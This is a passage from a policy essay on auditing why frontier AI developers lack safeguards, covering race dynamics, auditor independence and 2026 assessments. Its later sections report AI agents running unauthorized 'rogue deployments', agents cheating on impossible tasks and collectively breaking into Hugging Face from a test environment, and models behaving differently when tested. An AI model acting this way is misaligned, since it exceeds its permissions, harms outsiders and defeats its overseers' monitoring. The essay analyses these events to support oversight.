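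Outsiders also can't easily confirm Anthropic's delay, so rivals have little reason to match it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The best outside evidence is that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors.

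WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. We can infer almost nothing from the rise about what the delay cost, because the shares were joining a widely followed index that evening, which forced some funds to buy them.

An earlier decision is stronger evidence that a developer will sometimes sacrifice some of its lead to be cautious. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said, in a post that Tech Trenches quotes, that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. If so, the race doesn't force companies to release a model as soon as they can. Still, the delay may have improved Anthropic's reputation, and the estimate of the lost lead comes from its own chief executive.

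The record supports a moderate version of the race argument. Developers give up a little of their lead, and occasionally more, to take precautions, but none has adopted anything like the pace that Gan's common rule would set. However, they would behave the same way if they thought the risk was a few percent and had no fear of their rivals, and we can't tell from public statements which explanation is true.

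### Safety research that rivals can copy

A race gives companies a reason to neglect safety, even if they can't copy each other's research. Research that is easy to copy creates a separate problem, which could occur without a race.

Suppose a new method for detecting deceptive models would cost $50 million to develop and would save each of five developers $20 million in accident losses. The method is worth $100 million to the five together, but no developer will pay for it alone. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $10 million and save $20 million.

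With so few developers, this problem looks solvable. Even if two refused to contribute, the other three could pay about $16.7 million each and still gain more than they spent. The main obstacles are distrust and competition law, which limits agreements between rivals. But joint research is easier to defend than an agreement on prices. Gan notes that the US Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and standards bodies by their effects, which could allow genuine safety work.

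A joint venture wouldn't be enough if most of the benefit went to the public. If the method cost $150 million and was worth $300 million to outsiders but only $100 million to the five developers together, it would be well worth having, but the developers would not buy it. The remedy would then be public money or a requirement, because the research would lose the developers money even if they shared the cost.

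Developers can keep research secret if it helps to sell their models, but rivals then have to repeat the work or do without it. Research on rare catastrophes does less to attract customers, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that companies neglect it. The paper's evidence is mainly reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Competition for speed would explain those reports at least as well as a shortage of research would.

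Developers publish a good deal of safety research, whereas we might expect them to do very little of it, or to hide it, if copying were a severe problem. Amodei's first essay links to Anthropic's alignment research, the principles it uses to train Claude and a redacted report on the risks of its models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google useful, partly because they often reveal things that embarrass the companies.

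Publishing must therefore bring a company some benefit that its rivals can't take. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests that the benefit is largely in recruiting. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies almost always then take more interest in the practice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which others adopt published methods to attract the same people. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to get the job, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

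The publications suggest that copying doesn't stop developers from doing safety research, and that the problem is smaller for work that attracts staff or customers. They are much weaker evidence of whether developers do enough safety research overall. Researchers can build a reputation by publishing an interesting flaw, but not by repeating a rival's safety test on a larger model. Large experiments also use chips that could be training the next model or serving customers, and a count of papers doesn't show how a company divides its chips among these uses. Gan's 5% for safety is an assumption, but auditors could look up the real figure. They could also ask whether managers turned down a project because rivals would benefit, because it would delay a release, or because they doubted it would work.

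The models also differ on how extra safety research would affect the race. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety makes it easier for firms to pace themselves, because they give up less speed by staying safe. In Gan's model, more productive safety research makes the labs race harder, which cancels 26% to 34% of the improvement. The risk still falls, so the research would be worth funding if it were cheap enough, but it wouldn't replace a limit on speed.

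Copying could even help if labs copied each other's capabilities research. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish all their capabilities research slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none of them can get ahead. Real companies would publish late or withhold their best ideas, which would restore much of the race. Foreign developers, which Gan's model leaves out, could also read the results.

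## Designing an audit that can tell the causes apart

Safety auditors usually ask whether a safeguard exists and works. Anyone choosing a rule also needs to know why a safeguard is missing, so auditors have to examine budgets, meeting minutes, contracts and release schedules, and interview the people who made the decision.

### The causes and the evidence they leave

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
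|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Managers knew the total expected harm but weighed the safeguard's cost only against the company's share | The safeguard would have saved the company more than it cost |
| Safety that customers can't observe | Published claims are rosier than internal records, and customers pay more when they can get proof | Customers who could check the safeguard would not pay for it |
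| Competition for speed | Managers cut tests short after a rival's launch and gave the rival as the reason | Tests were just as short when no rival was close, or the safeguard would not have delayed anything |
| Research that rivals could copy | Managers rejected a project because rivals would benefit, but funded similar work they could keep secret | The company freely publishes comparable research, or rejected secret projects too |
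| Ignorance | Nobody at the company had identified the danger, and nor had outside experts | Staff had written a warning, or managers had turned down a test that would have revealed the danger |
| Plain error | A wrong figure or a lost message explains the decision, and managers reversed it when someone told them | The gap stayed open after the correction, or several companies have it |

The table assumes that the safeguard is worth its cost to society. If the managers' file contains a careful estimate that it isn't, the auditor should check that estimate before looking for a cause.

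A single record rarely identifies the cause. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more often it would turn up under one cause than under the others. Suppose an auditor starts by thinking that an externality, a race and an error are equally likely, and then finds a record showing that managers cut a test short a week after a rival's launch. If such a record turns up in 60% of cases caused by a race, 20% of those caused by an externality and 10% of those caused by an error, the chance that a race was the cause rises from 33% to 67%. The percentages are guesses, but writing them down makes the auditor consider what else could have produced the same record.

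### Reading a company's records

A refused budget request shows that someone at the company knew about the safeguard and roughly what it would cost. The refusal alone proves little, since every company turns down some good ideas. The auditor should compare it with requests that the same managers approved. Suppose they fund any security project that saves the company at least $1.50 for each dollar spent. The monitoring in the $60 million example would save the developer $0.30 per dollar and outsiders $1.70, so refusing it would fit their usual practice, and an externality would explain the refusal well. If they refused a project that would save the company $3 per dollar, harm to outsiders could not be the reason, and the auditor should look for a mistake or a deadline.

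Engineers who expect a refusal may not ask at all. Requests that were never made are harder to find, so the auditor has to interview engineers as well as read the files.

The auditor needs to know who saw a risk estimate and when. If an engineer's warning never reached the executive who approved the release, the cause may be a failure to pass it on, unless managers had made clear that they didn't want such warnings. If the executive did see it, ignorance is no longer a good explanation. The auditor should then look for an estimate of the company's own share of the harm. In the example, the expected damage without monitoring is $200 million a year, of which the developer bears $30 million. A memo containing both figures and a recommendation against monitoring because "our exposure is only $30 million" would come close to proving an externality.

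Companies change release dates for many reasons, so the auditor needs a copy of the schedule from before the rival's launch and a list of the tests that managers dropped after it. If the company released earlier by adding staff and still ran every test, competition sped up the release without making the company less careful. The auditor should also ask for the managers' reasons. If a manager dropped a safeguard because the rival's launch had made that safeguard less useful, that is a claim about risk, which the auditor can check.

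Differences between a developer's public claims and its internal records point to hidden information. For example, a developer might report four weeks of safety testing when its logs show nine days. One such difference could be an honest error, but honest errors should sometimes make the company look worse than it is. If they are equally likely to go either way, the chance that ten out of ten make the company look better is about 1 in 1,000. The auditor still has to find out whether customers would have paid for the missing tests. Lost bids and customers' security questionnaires may show this.

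### Finding the figures in the $60 million example

| Figure | Record that would supply it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring costs $60 million a year | Engineers' budget request, suppliers' quotes, computing bills | Managers may overstate the cost of a safeguard they don't want |
| An accident causes $20 billion of damage | Payments networks' records of past outages | The developer doesn't hold these, and past outages may have been much smaller |
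| Monitoring cuts the yearly chance from 1.0% to 0.4% | Logs of agents exceeding their permissions, and trials with and without monitoring | Nobody has seen the full accident, so analysts must extrapolate |
| The developer bears 15% of the damage | Customer contracts, refund terms, the finance team's forecast of lost sales | The forecast may leave out damage to the company's reputation |
| Lawsuits would add another 20% | The legal department's estimate, insurance policies | Lawyers may refuse to hand over their advice |
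| Customers would pay $20 million more for monitored agents | Price trials and lost bids | Customers may say they would pay and then not do so |
| Monitoring at each of four other developers would prevent only $20 million of harm | Those developers' usage logs | The first developer's auditor can't see them |

Some of these figures need more precision than others. If the contracts and legal estimates put the developer's share of the damage between 20% and 40%, refining that figure won't change the answer, because the developer would buy monitoring only if its share were at least half. If the first estimates of how much monitoring cuts the chance of an accident range from 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points, they fall on both sides of the 0.3 break-even point, so the auditor should spend the remaining time on the logs and trials.

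The records may also show two causes at once. Suppose the developer releases a new agent every year, and connecting it to the monitoring system takes a month, during which a rival would take $80 million of the developer's profits. If the developer had to bear all the damage, it still wouldn't buy monitoring, which would save it $120 million but cost it $140 million. If instead every developer had to wait the same month, monitoring would still cost the developer $60 million and save it only $18 million. The developer would buy monitoring only if both changes were made. An auditor who finds one cause should therefore check whether removing it alone would have been enough.

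### Comparing companies, and comparing before with after

An audit of one company usually shows how its managers decided under one set of incentives, but it can't show what they would have done under different ones.

The simplest test is to check whether other companies have the same gap. If five developers each had an independent 20% chance of overlooking a safeguard, the chance that all five would overlook it is 0.03%. The real chance is higher, because staff move between companies and take their habits with them. A gap that recurs across companies is still unlikely to be a simple mistake, but any other cause in the table could explain it, or the safeguard may not be worth its cost.

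Comparing companies can help an audit tell the causes apart. If safeguards are weak because the harm falls on outsiders, companies that would have to pay for more of the damage should have better safeguards. If they are weak because customers can't observe safety, companies whose customers inspect them should do better. If the cause is a race between companies, one with a secure lead should test for longer than one with a rival a month behind.

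Auditors can sometimes make a similar comparison within a company. If a company monitors the agents it sells but not the ones it is testing, it knows how to monitor agents, so ignorance is a poor explanation. A more likely explanation is that customers can complain about the agents they buy, while outsiders affected by the company's tests can't. The company may also believe that its test environments are secure. In 2026, that belief was wrong at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

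Auditors can compare a company's safety testing before and after a rival's release. Suppose developer A's safety tests took 30 days on average before a rival's launch and 18 days afterwards. Better testing tools might explain some of the fall. Developer B uses the same tools but doesn't compete with that rival, and its tests went from 28 days to 25 over the same period. If A's tests would otherwise have shortened by the same 3 days, the launch accounts for the other 9. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

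The method is hard to apply to frontier AI because nearly all the developers compete, so there may be no good developer B. Each also releases only a few models a year. But five developers releasing four models each would supply 20 cases a year, which might be enough to show a pattern if auditors recorded testing times and launch dates the same way at every developer.

Brundage and colleagues see comparison as one of the main benefits of auditors who work with several companies, but they also mention the risk of information leaking between companies. Release dates are especially sensitive, because a developer that learned its rivals' plans might rush to release first or collude with them. It would be safer for auditors to send their figures to a public body that published only the combined results.

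### Brundage and colleagues' proposal

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate report on one product can give a false impression of the rest. A company might control its main product well while giving an internal model much broader permissions, or protect its public service while leaving its model weights easy to steal. Auditors would therefore look at computing hardware and how managers make decisions, as well as the models.

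Auditors would examine records including board minutes, approval emails, request tickets and decision logs. To protect secrets, they could read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices or on devices the company monitors. The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with auditors seeing more and taking less on trust at each higher level. It aims to check companies' safety claims and practices, so the last column below extends the levels to cover why a safeguard is missing.

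| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors see | What they could learn about causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | That a gap exists, and the company's own explanation |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Decision records, test logs, use of computing power, interviews across departments | Why managers refused a budget, who saw a risk estimate, why a release date moved, and whether claims match records |
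| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system or decision, and safety-related messages as staff send them | How decisions change before and after a rival's launch, and most of what a company tries to hide |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Whether rivals are keeping a mutual promise even if each is determined to cheat |

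AAL-1 audits are probably enough to show whether a gap recurs across companies but not to explain it, because the auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. A government could start with AAL-1 audits of five developers, which would cost $1.5 million to $3 million, and pay for AAL-2 only where it found an important gap. In the $60 million example, a rule covering all five developers would lose $110 million a year, while one covering only the first would gain $50 million, so even five AAL-2 audits would be worth paying for if they showed which rule to choose.

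Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment.

At AAL-2, auditors assume that the records they sample are typical and that the company isn't deceiving them. Those assumptions are risky when the findings may lead to regulation, because managers who know that auditors will read the minutes may stop writing down their real reasons. Auditors should therefore give more weight to documents that predate the audit and to records that are hard to rewrite, such as the times in a test log or records of the computing power a safety team received. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so auditors should compare test results with logs of ordinary use.

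Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses to hand over a record without good reason, auditors should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do. That would justify treating the gap as real, but it wouldn't reveal the cause, because the company might be hiding a race with competitors, an embarrassing mistake or a warning it ignored.

### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

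A developer may care a great deal about which cause the auditor reports. If it fears an expensive rule, it would like the auditor to find that it made an honest mistake and has already corrected it, but if it wants a rule to slow down its rivals, it would rather the auditor blamed competition. A developer that also chooses and pays the auditor has a way to influence the finding.

The best evidence on this problem comes from industrial pollution audits in Gujarat, India. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions each year. The rules looked strict. Each audit team could take on at most 15 plants, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

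Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state regulator at 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was often too little to cover proper measurements.
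- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To see how honest the old system was, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at a sample of its plants. The auditors had evidently invented many of their figures. They had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had also put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range.

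Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant met the standard. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

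Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, while the engineers found 14% there. The experiment can't show which of the new system's four parts had the most effect, because every plant under it got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A higher fee does little good if nobody checks the readings, and checks do less good if a lenient auditor can expect more work from the same plant.

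It is uncertain how well the result would carry over to frontier AI. In Gujarat, engineers could check an auditor's reading by returning to the plant ten days later and measuring the same chimney. An auditor's finding about why a manager refused a budget can't be checked by measurement, and the nearest equivalent is to give a second auditor the same files and see whether they reach the same conclusion. The Gujarat plants also had good reason to fear an honest report, since the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. AI developers might not change their behavior if an honest audit had no consequences.

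### The lesson of credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began to charge the issuers, the companies and governments that sell the bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this change to study how payment affects judgment. Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched in 1974, four years after Moody's, so the researchers could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch.

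When S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to the same level as Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, because the expected fees were higher or the credit quality was lower. That pattern makes it less likely that S&P had become more optimistic about bonds in general.

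Selling other services to the same client can add to the problem. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, a study of Indian rating agencies, found that issuers that also bought other services received higher ratings, although they defaulted more often. Both differences grew with the amount they paid. An AI auditor that also sells safety advice to a developer would have a similar reason to be lenient, so the two jobs should go to different firms.

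The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that having issuers pay for their bonds' ratings gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the center of the 2008 financial crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less often. But ratings can rank bonds correctly and still understate the risk of every one. A correct ranking might be enough for a customer choosing between two AI developers, while a government deciding whether a safeguard is worth $60 million needs to know how large the risk is.

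*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* argues that when a bond issuer pays a rating agency, the contract between them should make it easier for the agency to obtain non-public information. AI developers might likewise be more open with auditors they have chosen. If developers no longer chose their auditors, giving auditors a legal right to see the developers' records could make up for some of the lost access.

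Having the users of ratings pay for them doesn't remove bias either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports evidence that agencies paid by investors tend to favor what those investors want, although scrutiny from the rated company's own investors can counteract this. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay for AI audits because insurers need accurate estimates of risk. But an insurer might still welcome an auditor who overstated the risk if that helped justify a higher premium.

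### Private or public auditors

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | The developer cooperates, and the supply of auditors can grow quickly | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| Random assignment | The developer can't shop for a lenient auditor | If fees are too low, the auditor may skimp on the work or accept money on the side |
| Pooled fees | The auditor's pay doesn't depend on pleasing one client | The developer may still influence the auditor if it does the choosing, and whoever runs the pool may have a bias |
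| Public auditors | They don't need clients, and the law can give them access | They hire slowly, face political pressure and may hope for jobs in the industry |

Random assignment and pooled fees work best together, as they did in Gujarat. Both would be harder to arrange for frontier AI, which has few developers and few auditors. Rules in other industries often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited only five frontier developers would receive an average of 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI may need a higher limit. They would let developers pay for AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits for now, with safeguards against conflicts of interest, but would require someone else to pay for AAL-3 audits.

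*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared who does the auditing in nine regimes, including aviation, medical devices, company accounts, radio equipment and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. It found that public bodies do more of the work when accidents could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive and claims are expensive to check. They also do more in industries with only a few large companies. In aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, government staff help to write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. Radio devices are too numerous and usually not dangerous enough for this much government involvement, so private firms do most of the checking.

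Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies, or experts they appoint, carry out tests that need access to an AI model's inner workings and could reveal dangerous information. They would leave audits of management and security mostly to private firms under public supervision, because people in other industries already know how to do them. Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors more generally, because they think governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology. They also worry about giving one institution too much power over AI.

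The study of nine regimes is a useful guide to what governments do, but it didn't measure whether any of the audits were effective, so it is weak evidence of what works. Some of its measures are also crude, such as counting news search results to judge public concern. Aviation had some of the heaviest public involvement of the nine, yet Brundage and colleagues partly blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters on a system that let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work. A public auditor loses most of its independence when it delegates the checking to the company.

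Most evidence about causes is in management records, which Stein and colleagues would let private auditors examine. That seems reasonable if a public body assigns the auditors, pays them from a common fund and has someone else recheck a sample of their conclusions. The FRONTIER Act would introduce licensing for auditors, which could keep out unqualified firms but wouldn't by itself stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed auditor. The public body should also decide what the evidence means. An auditor can establish that managers refused monitoring because lawsuits would cost the company little, but whether that justifies a rule depends on harm to outsiders and on conditions at other companies.

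Finding staff may be the hardest part. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country with a large AI industry would need hundreds of public employees for auditing if the risks prove serious. They call this a rough approximation, based on an American AI market worth $25 billion in 2024. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide specialized in independent safety assessments of frontier AI at the end of 2025. The British government's institute had more than 100 technical staff, while METR had between 21 and 50. With so few people, auditors may have to start with a handful of decisions at each company, such as the last release that followed a rival's launch and the largest safety request that managers refused.

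## What published assessments have shown so far

By early December 2026, no published audit had tried to explain why a frontier developer lacked a particular safeguard. Outsiders had examined the companies in other ways, some with access to a good deal of private information. Their reports are good evidence of several safety gaps but contain very little about the causes, partly because the companies chose what the examiners could see.

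METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models before release, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, mostly from public information.

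| Assessment | What the assessors could see | Who could change the report | Main finding | Cause it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report | Internal models, their unedited reasoning, and private facts about how each company used and monitored AI | Companies could remove private facts about themselves but couldn't block publication | Internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorized operations, but not ones that were very hard to stop | None |
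| Hugging Face inquiry | More than 1,000 transcripts of agents' activity, over six days at OpenAI's offices | OpenAI could remove private facts, and it suggested other edits | Hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack | None, because the company's decisions were mostly out of scope |
| Government tests | Models, some of them unreleased | Unclear, since many results stay private | Problems that developers then fixed | None |
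| AI Safety Index | Public documents and five companies' survey answers | The institute and its reviewers, though companies decided what to disclose | The best overall grade was C+, and four companies had weakened their promises to pause | Weak support for a race, and for disagreement about risk at one company |

### What METR saw at four companies

METR concluded that in February and March 2026, AI companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring, but METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

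The companies could not veto the public report, whereas METR had needed approval for some earlier ones. But a company could withdraw without explanation at any time before approving its private information for publication, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company did so. Companies could also remove or disguise their private information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it seemed highly relevant to the conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

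These compromises may have little effect on an estimate of risk, but they remove much of the information needed to identify causes. A manager's reason for leaving agents unmonitored doesn't affect what the agents could do, so a company could redact it and METR would have no need to mention the redaction. Comparisons between companies would also have helped to distinguish the causes.

The report helps establish what the companies knew and when. METR gave each company a private report before publishing the general one, so by July OpenAI almost certainly knew about the general danger from its own agents. The staff who set up the Hugging Face test may not have known about it, and a general warning doesn't identify the weak point in a particular test environment. To find out whether ignorance explains that incident, an auditor would have to ask who at OpenAI read METR's private report and what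 they did about it.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI allowed a much narrower inquiry after the break-in. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on the week of July 7 to 13. They did not cover OpenAI's investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thought the infrastructure compromise was probably more important for judging the incident's severity.

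The investigators took no payment from OpenAI. They were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other private information. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

They had very little time. They could read the agents' transcripts only at OpenAI's offices, and many were extremely long. Three people reading 14 hours a day for six days would have had about 15 minutes for each of 1,000 transcripts. They used AI models for much of the reading, and Wijk told the newspaper that the models' analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. Cotra said it took the team until the last day to discover the complex way the agents had organized themselves.

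More time would have improved the account of the agents' behavior, but it probably wouldn't have explained the company's behavior. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's researchers had accidentally given the agents impossible tasks. That error helps explain why the agents tried to cheat. It doesn't explain why the test environment failed to contain them, or show whether anyone had proposed a better environment and been turned down.

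OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an investigation, assisted by outside advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike, into why the company's safeguards failed. The cause of such a failure can mean the control that broke or the decision not to pay for a stronger one. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found that OpenAI's account lacked self-reflection, especially about its decisions and safety culture. METR has asked for independent investigations of root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such investigations would help a regulator choose a rule only if the investigators could question the people who set budgets and deadlines as well as the engineers.

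### Tests by government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). It already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May.

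Developers have fixed problems that CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found before release, so the tests evidently do some good. The fixes alone don't show whether the developers already knew about the problems, because even a developer that knew would probably correct a flaw that was cheap to fix once a government pointed it out just before a launch. To find out, the institutes could ask each developer for any earlier internal report of the same flaw.

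Outsiders can see only part of this work. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* lists published CAISI evaluations of Chinese models only: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, in a joint assessment with the British institute, Kimi K3. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House said in August it would not publish its framework for vetting models before release. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not know which companies the framework covered, who the evaluators were or what criteria they used. The government could keep dangerous details secret and still publish how many problems its testers found, how long developers took to fix them and how many the developers already knew about.

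A test of a model can also miss a weakness in the company that developed it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that, at the US government's request, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners to allow time for capability assessments, then released it to the public on July 9. Within days, agents running on GPT-5.6 and an unreleased prototype were breaking into Hugging Face from inside an OpenAI experiment. Capability tests of GPT-5.6 would not have shown how well OpenAI contained its experiments.

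### What the AI Safety Index can and can't explain

The AI Safety Index covers more companies than the other assessments but relies on much less private information. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded companies in six areas, using evidence gathered up to June 3. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for preparing for extreme risks from future systems.

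The institute could not verify what the companies told it and had to assume their official reports were true. Some low grades may reflect poor disclosure. For example, the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but xAI had not returned the survey. The index also mixes safeguards with opinions. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

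The weakened commitments are the index's best evidence about causes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened commitments that included pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, and some of these commitments now depend on what competitors do. Four companies probably didn't do this by accident, and they knew about the dangers because their original pledges described them. Pressure from rivals would explain the change, but so would a sincere belief that the old thresholds were too cautious or that a pause by one company would achieve little.

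The differences between companies' scores suggest that competition for speed isn't the only obstacle to safety. All nine companies compete, but their average scores range from 0.33 to 2.66, on a scale where an A is worth 4. The three with the strongest models scored highest. If speed were the only obstacle, they might be expected to score lowest, since they have the most to gain from a few weeks' advantage. But they also have more money and attract more scrutiny, and they might do even better without rivals.

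Mistral, which came last, may lack safeguards because its leaders think the risk is small. According to the reviewers, its leaders consistently downplay the dangers of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. If the leaders mean what they say, easing competitive pressure on the company would change little, because they would still see no reason to add the missing safeguards. A regulator could require the safeguards anyway, but would need its own evidence that the danger was large enough to justify them.

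### Reading the OpenAI monitoring case

In 2026, outside testers found that OpenAI was not monitoring part of its internal AI activity, and the company then expanded its monitoring. Its response makes a market failure look less likely, because a company that had left the gap open to save money or time would have had some reason to keep it open. An oversight or ignorance of the danger would explain the gap at least as well.

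A quick fix is stronger evidence that a gap was an oversight, rather than a deliberate saving, if the company did not expect the finding to become public. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely at first, and a company quickly fixes 90% of its oversights once someone points them out. If it would also fix 60% of its deliberate gaps to avoid bad publicity, a quick fix raises the chance of an oversight only from 50% to 60%. If the testers had reported privately and the company would then have fixed only 10% of its deliberate gaps, the same fix would raise the chance to 90%. These percentages are invented to illustrate why an auditor should record whether a company acted before or after it knew that a finding would be published.

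Showing a market failure would require records from before the test. Suppose an engineer at a developer asked for money to extend its monitoring, and a manager refused because nearly all of the benefit would go to outsiders. If the extension's total benefit to society exceeded its cost, the refusal would be strong evidence of an externality. If the manager instead refused because the work required a three-week pause in training and a rival was about to release a model, the likely cause would be a race between developers.

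An auditor should also ask why nobody inside the company had looked for the gap, since an externality can cause that ignorance. One gap isn't enough to tell, but oversight becomes a less plausible explanation if outside testers keep finding gaps that the company could have found with little effort, and the company still doesn't search for them itself.

### Audits that have barely begun

No audit under the White House Accord had been completed by early December. The six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, but set no date for them to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also promised to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. An auditor who started in December might therefore have little to measure a company against for the first month.

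Under the Accord, auditors are to assess whether controls work as intended, Infosecurity Magazine reports, so they could meet its terms without asking why a control was missing. The Accord also sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test and no penalties for breaking it, according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. But companies and their auditors are free to agree to broader audits. A contract that gave auditors access to refused budget requests and old release schedules would make the first audits much more useful to a regulator, though a developer that feared an expensive rule might not want to sign one.

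The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which led the work on Brundage and colleagues' proposal, doesn't perform audits itself, as *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes. Brundage describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank that aims to make independent auditing effective and universal. Brundage and colleagues observed in January 2026 that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses private information. METR's risk report made some progress on publication, but the Hugging Face inquiry shows that companies still have a great deal of control over scope.

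### The missing records

Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether safeguards were missing or weak. The little evidence about why comes mainly from the AI Safety Index and is indirect. The 2026 incidents prove that developers' agents can harm outsiders, but not that a developer rejected a worthwhile precaution because outsiders would bear the harm. Proving that would require figures on costs and expected harm that companies rarely publish. The Future of Life Institute could not even assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights from theft.

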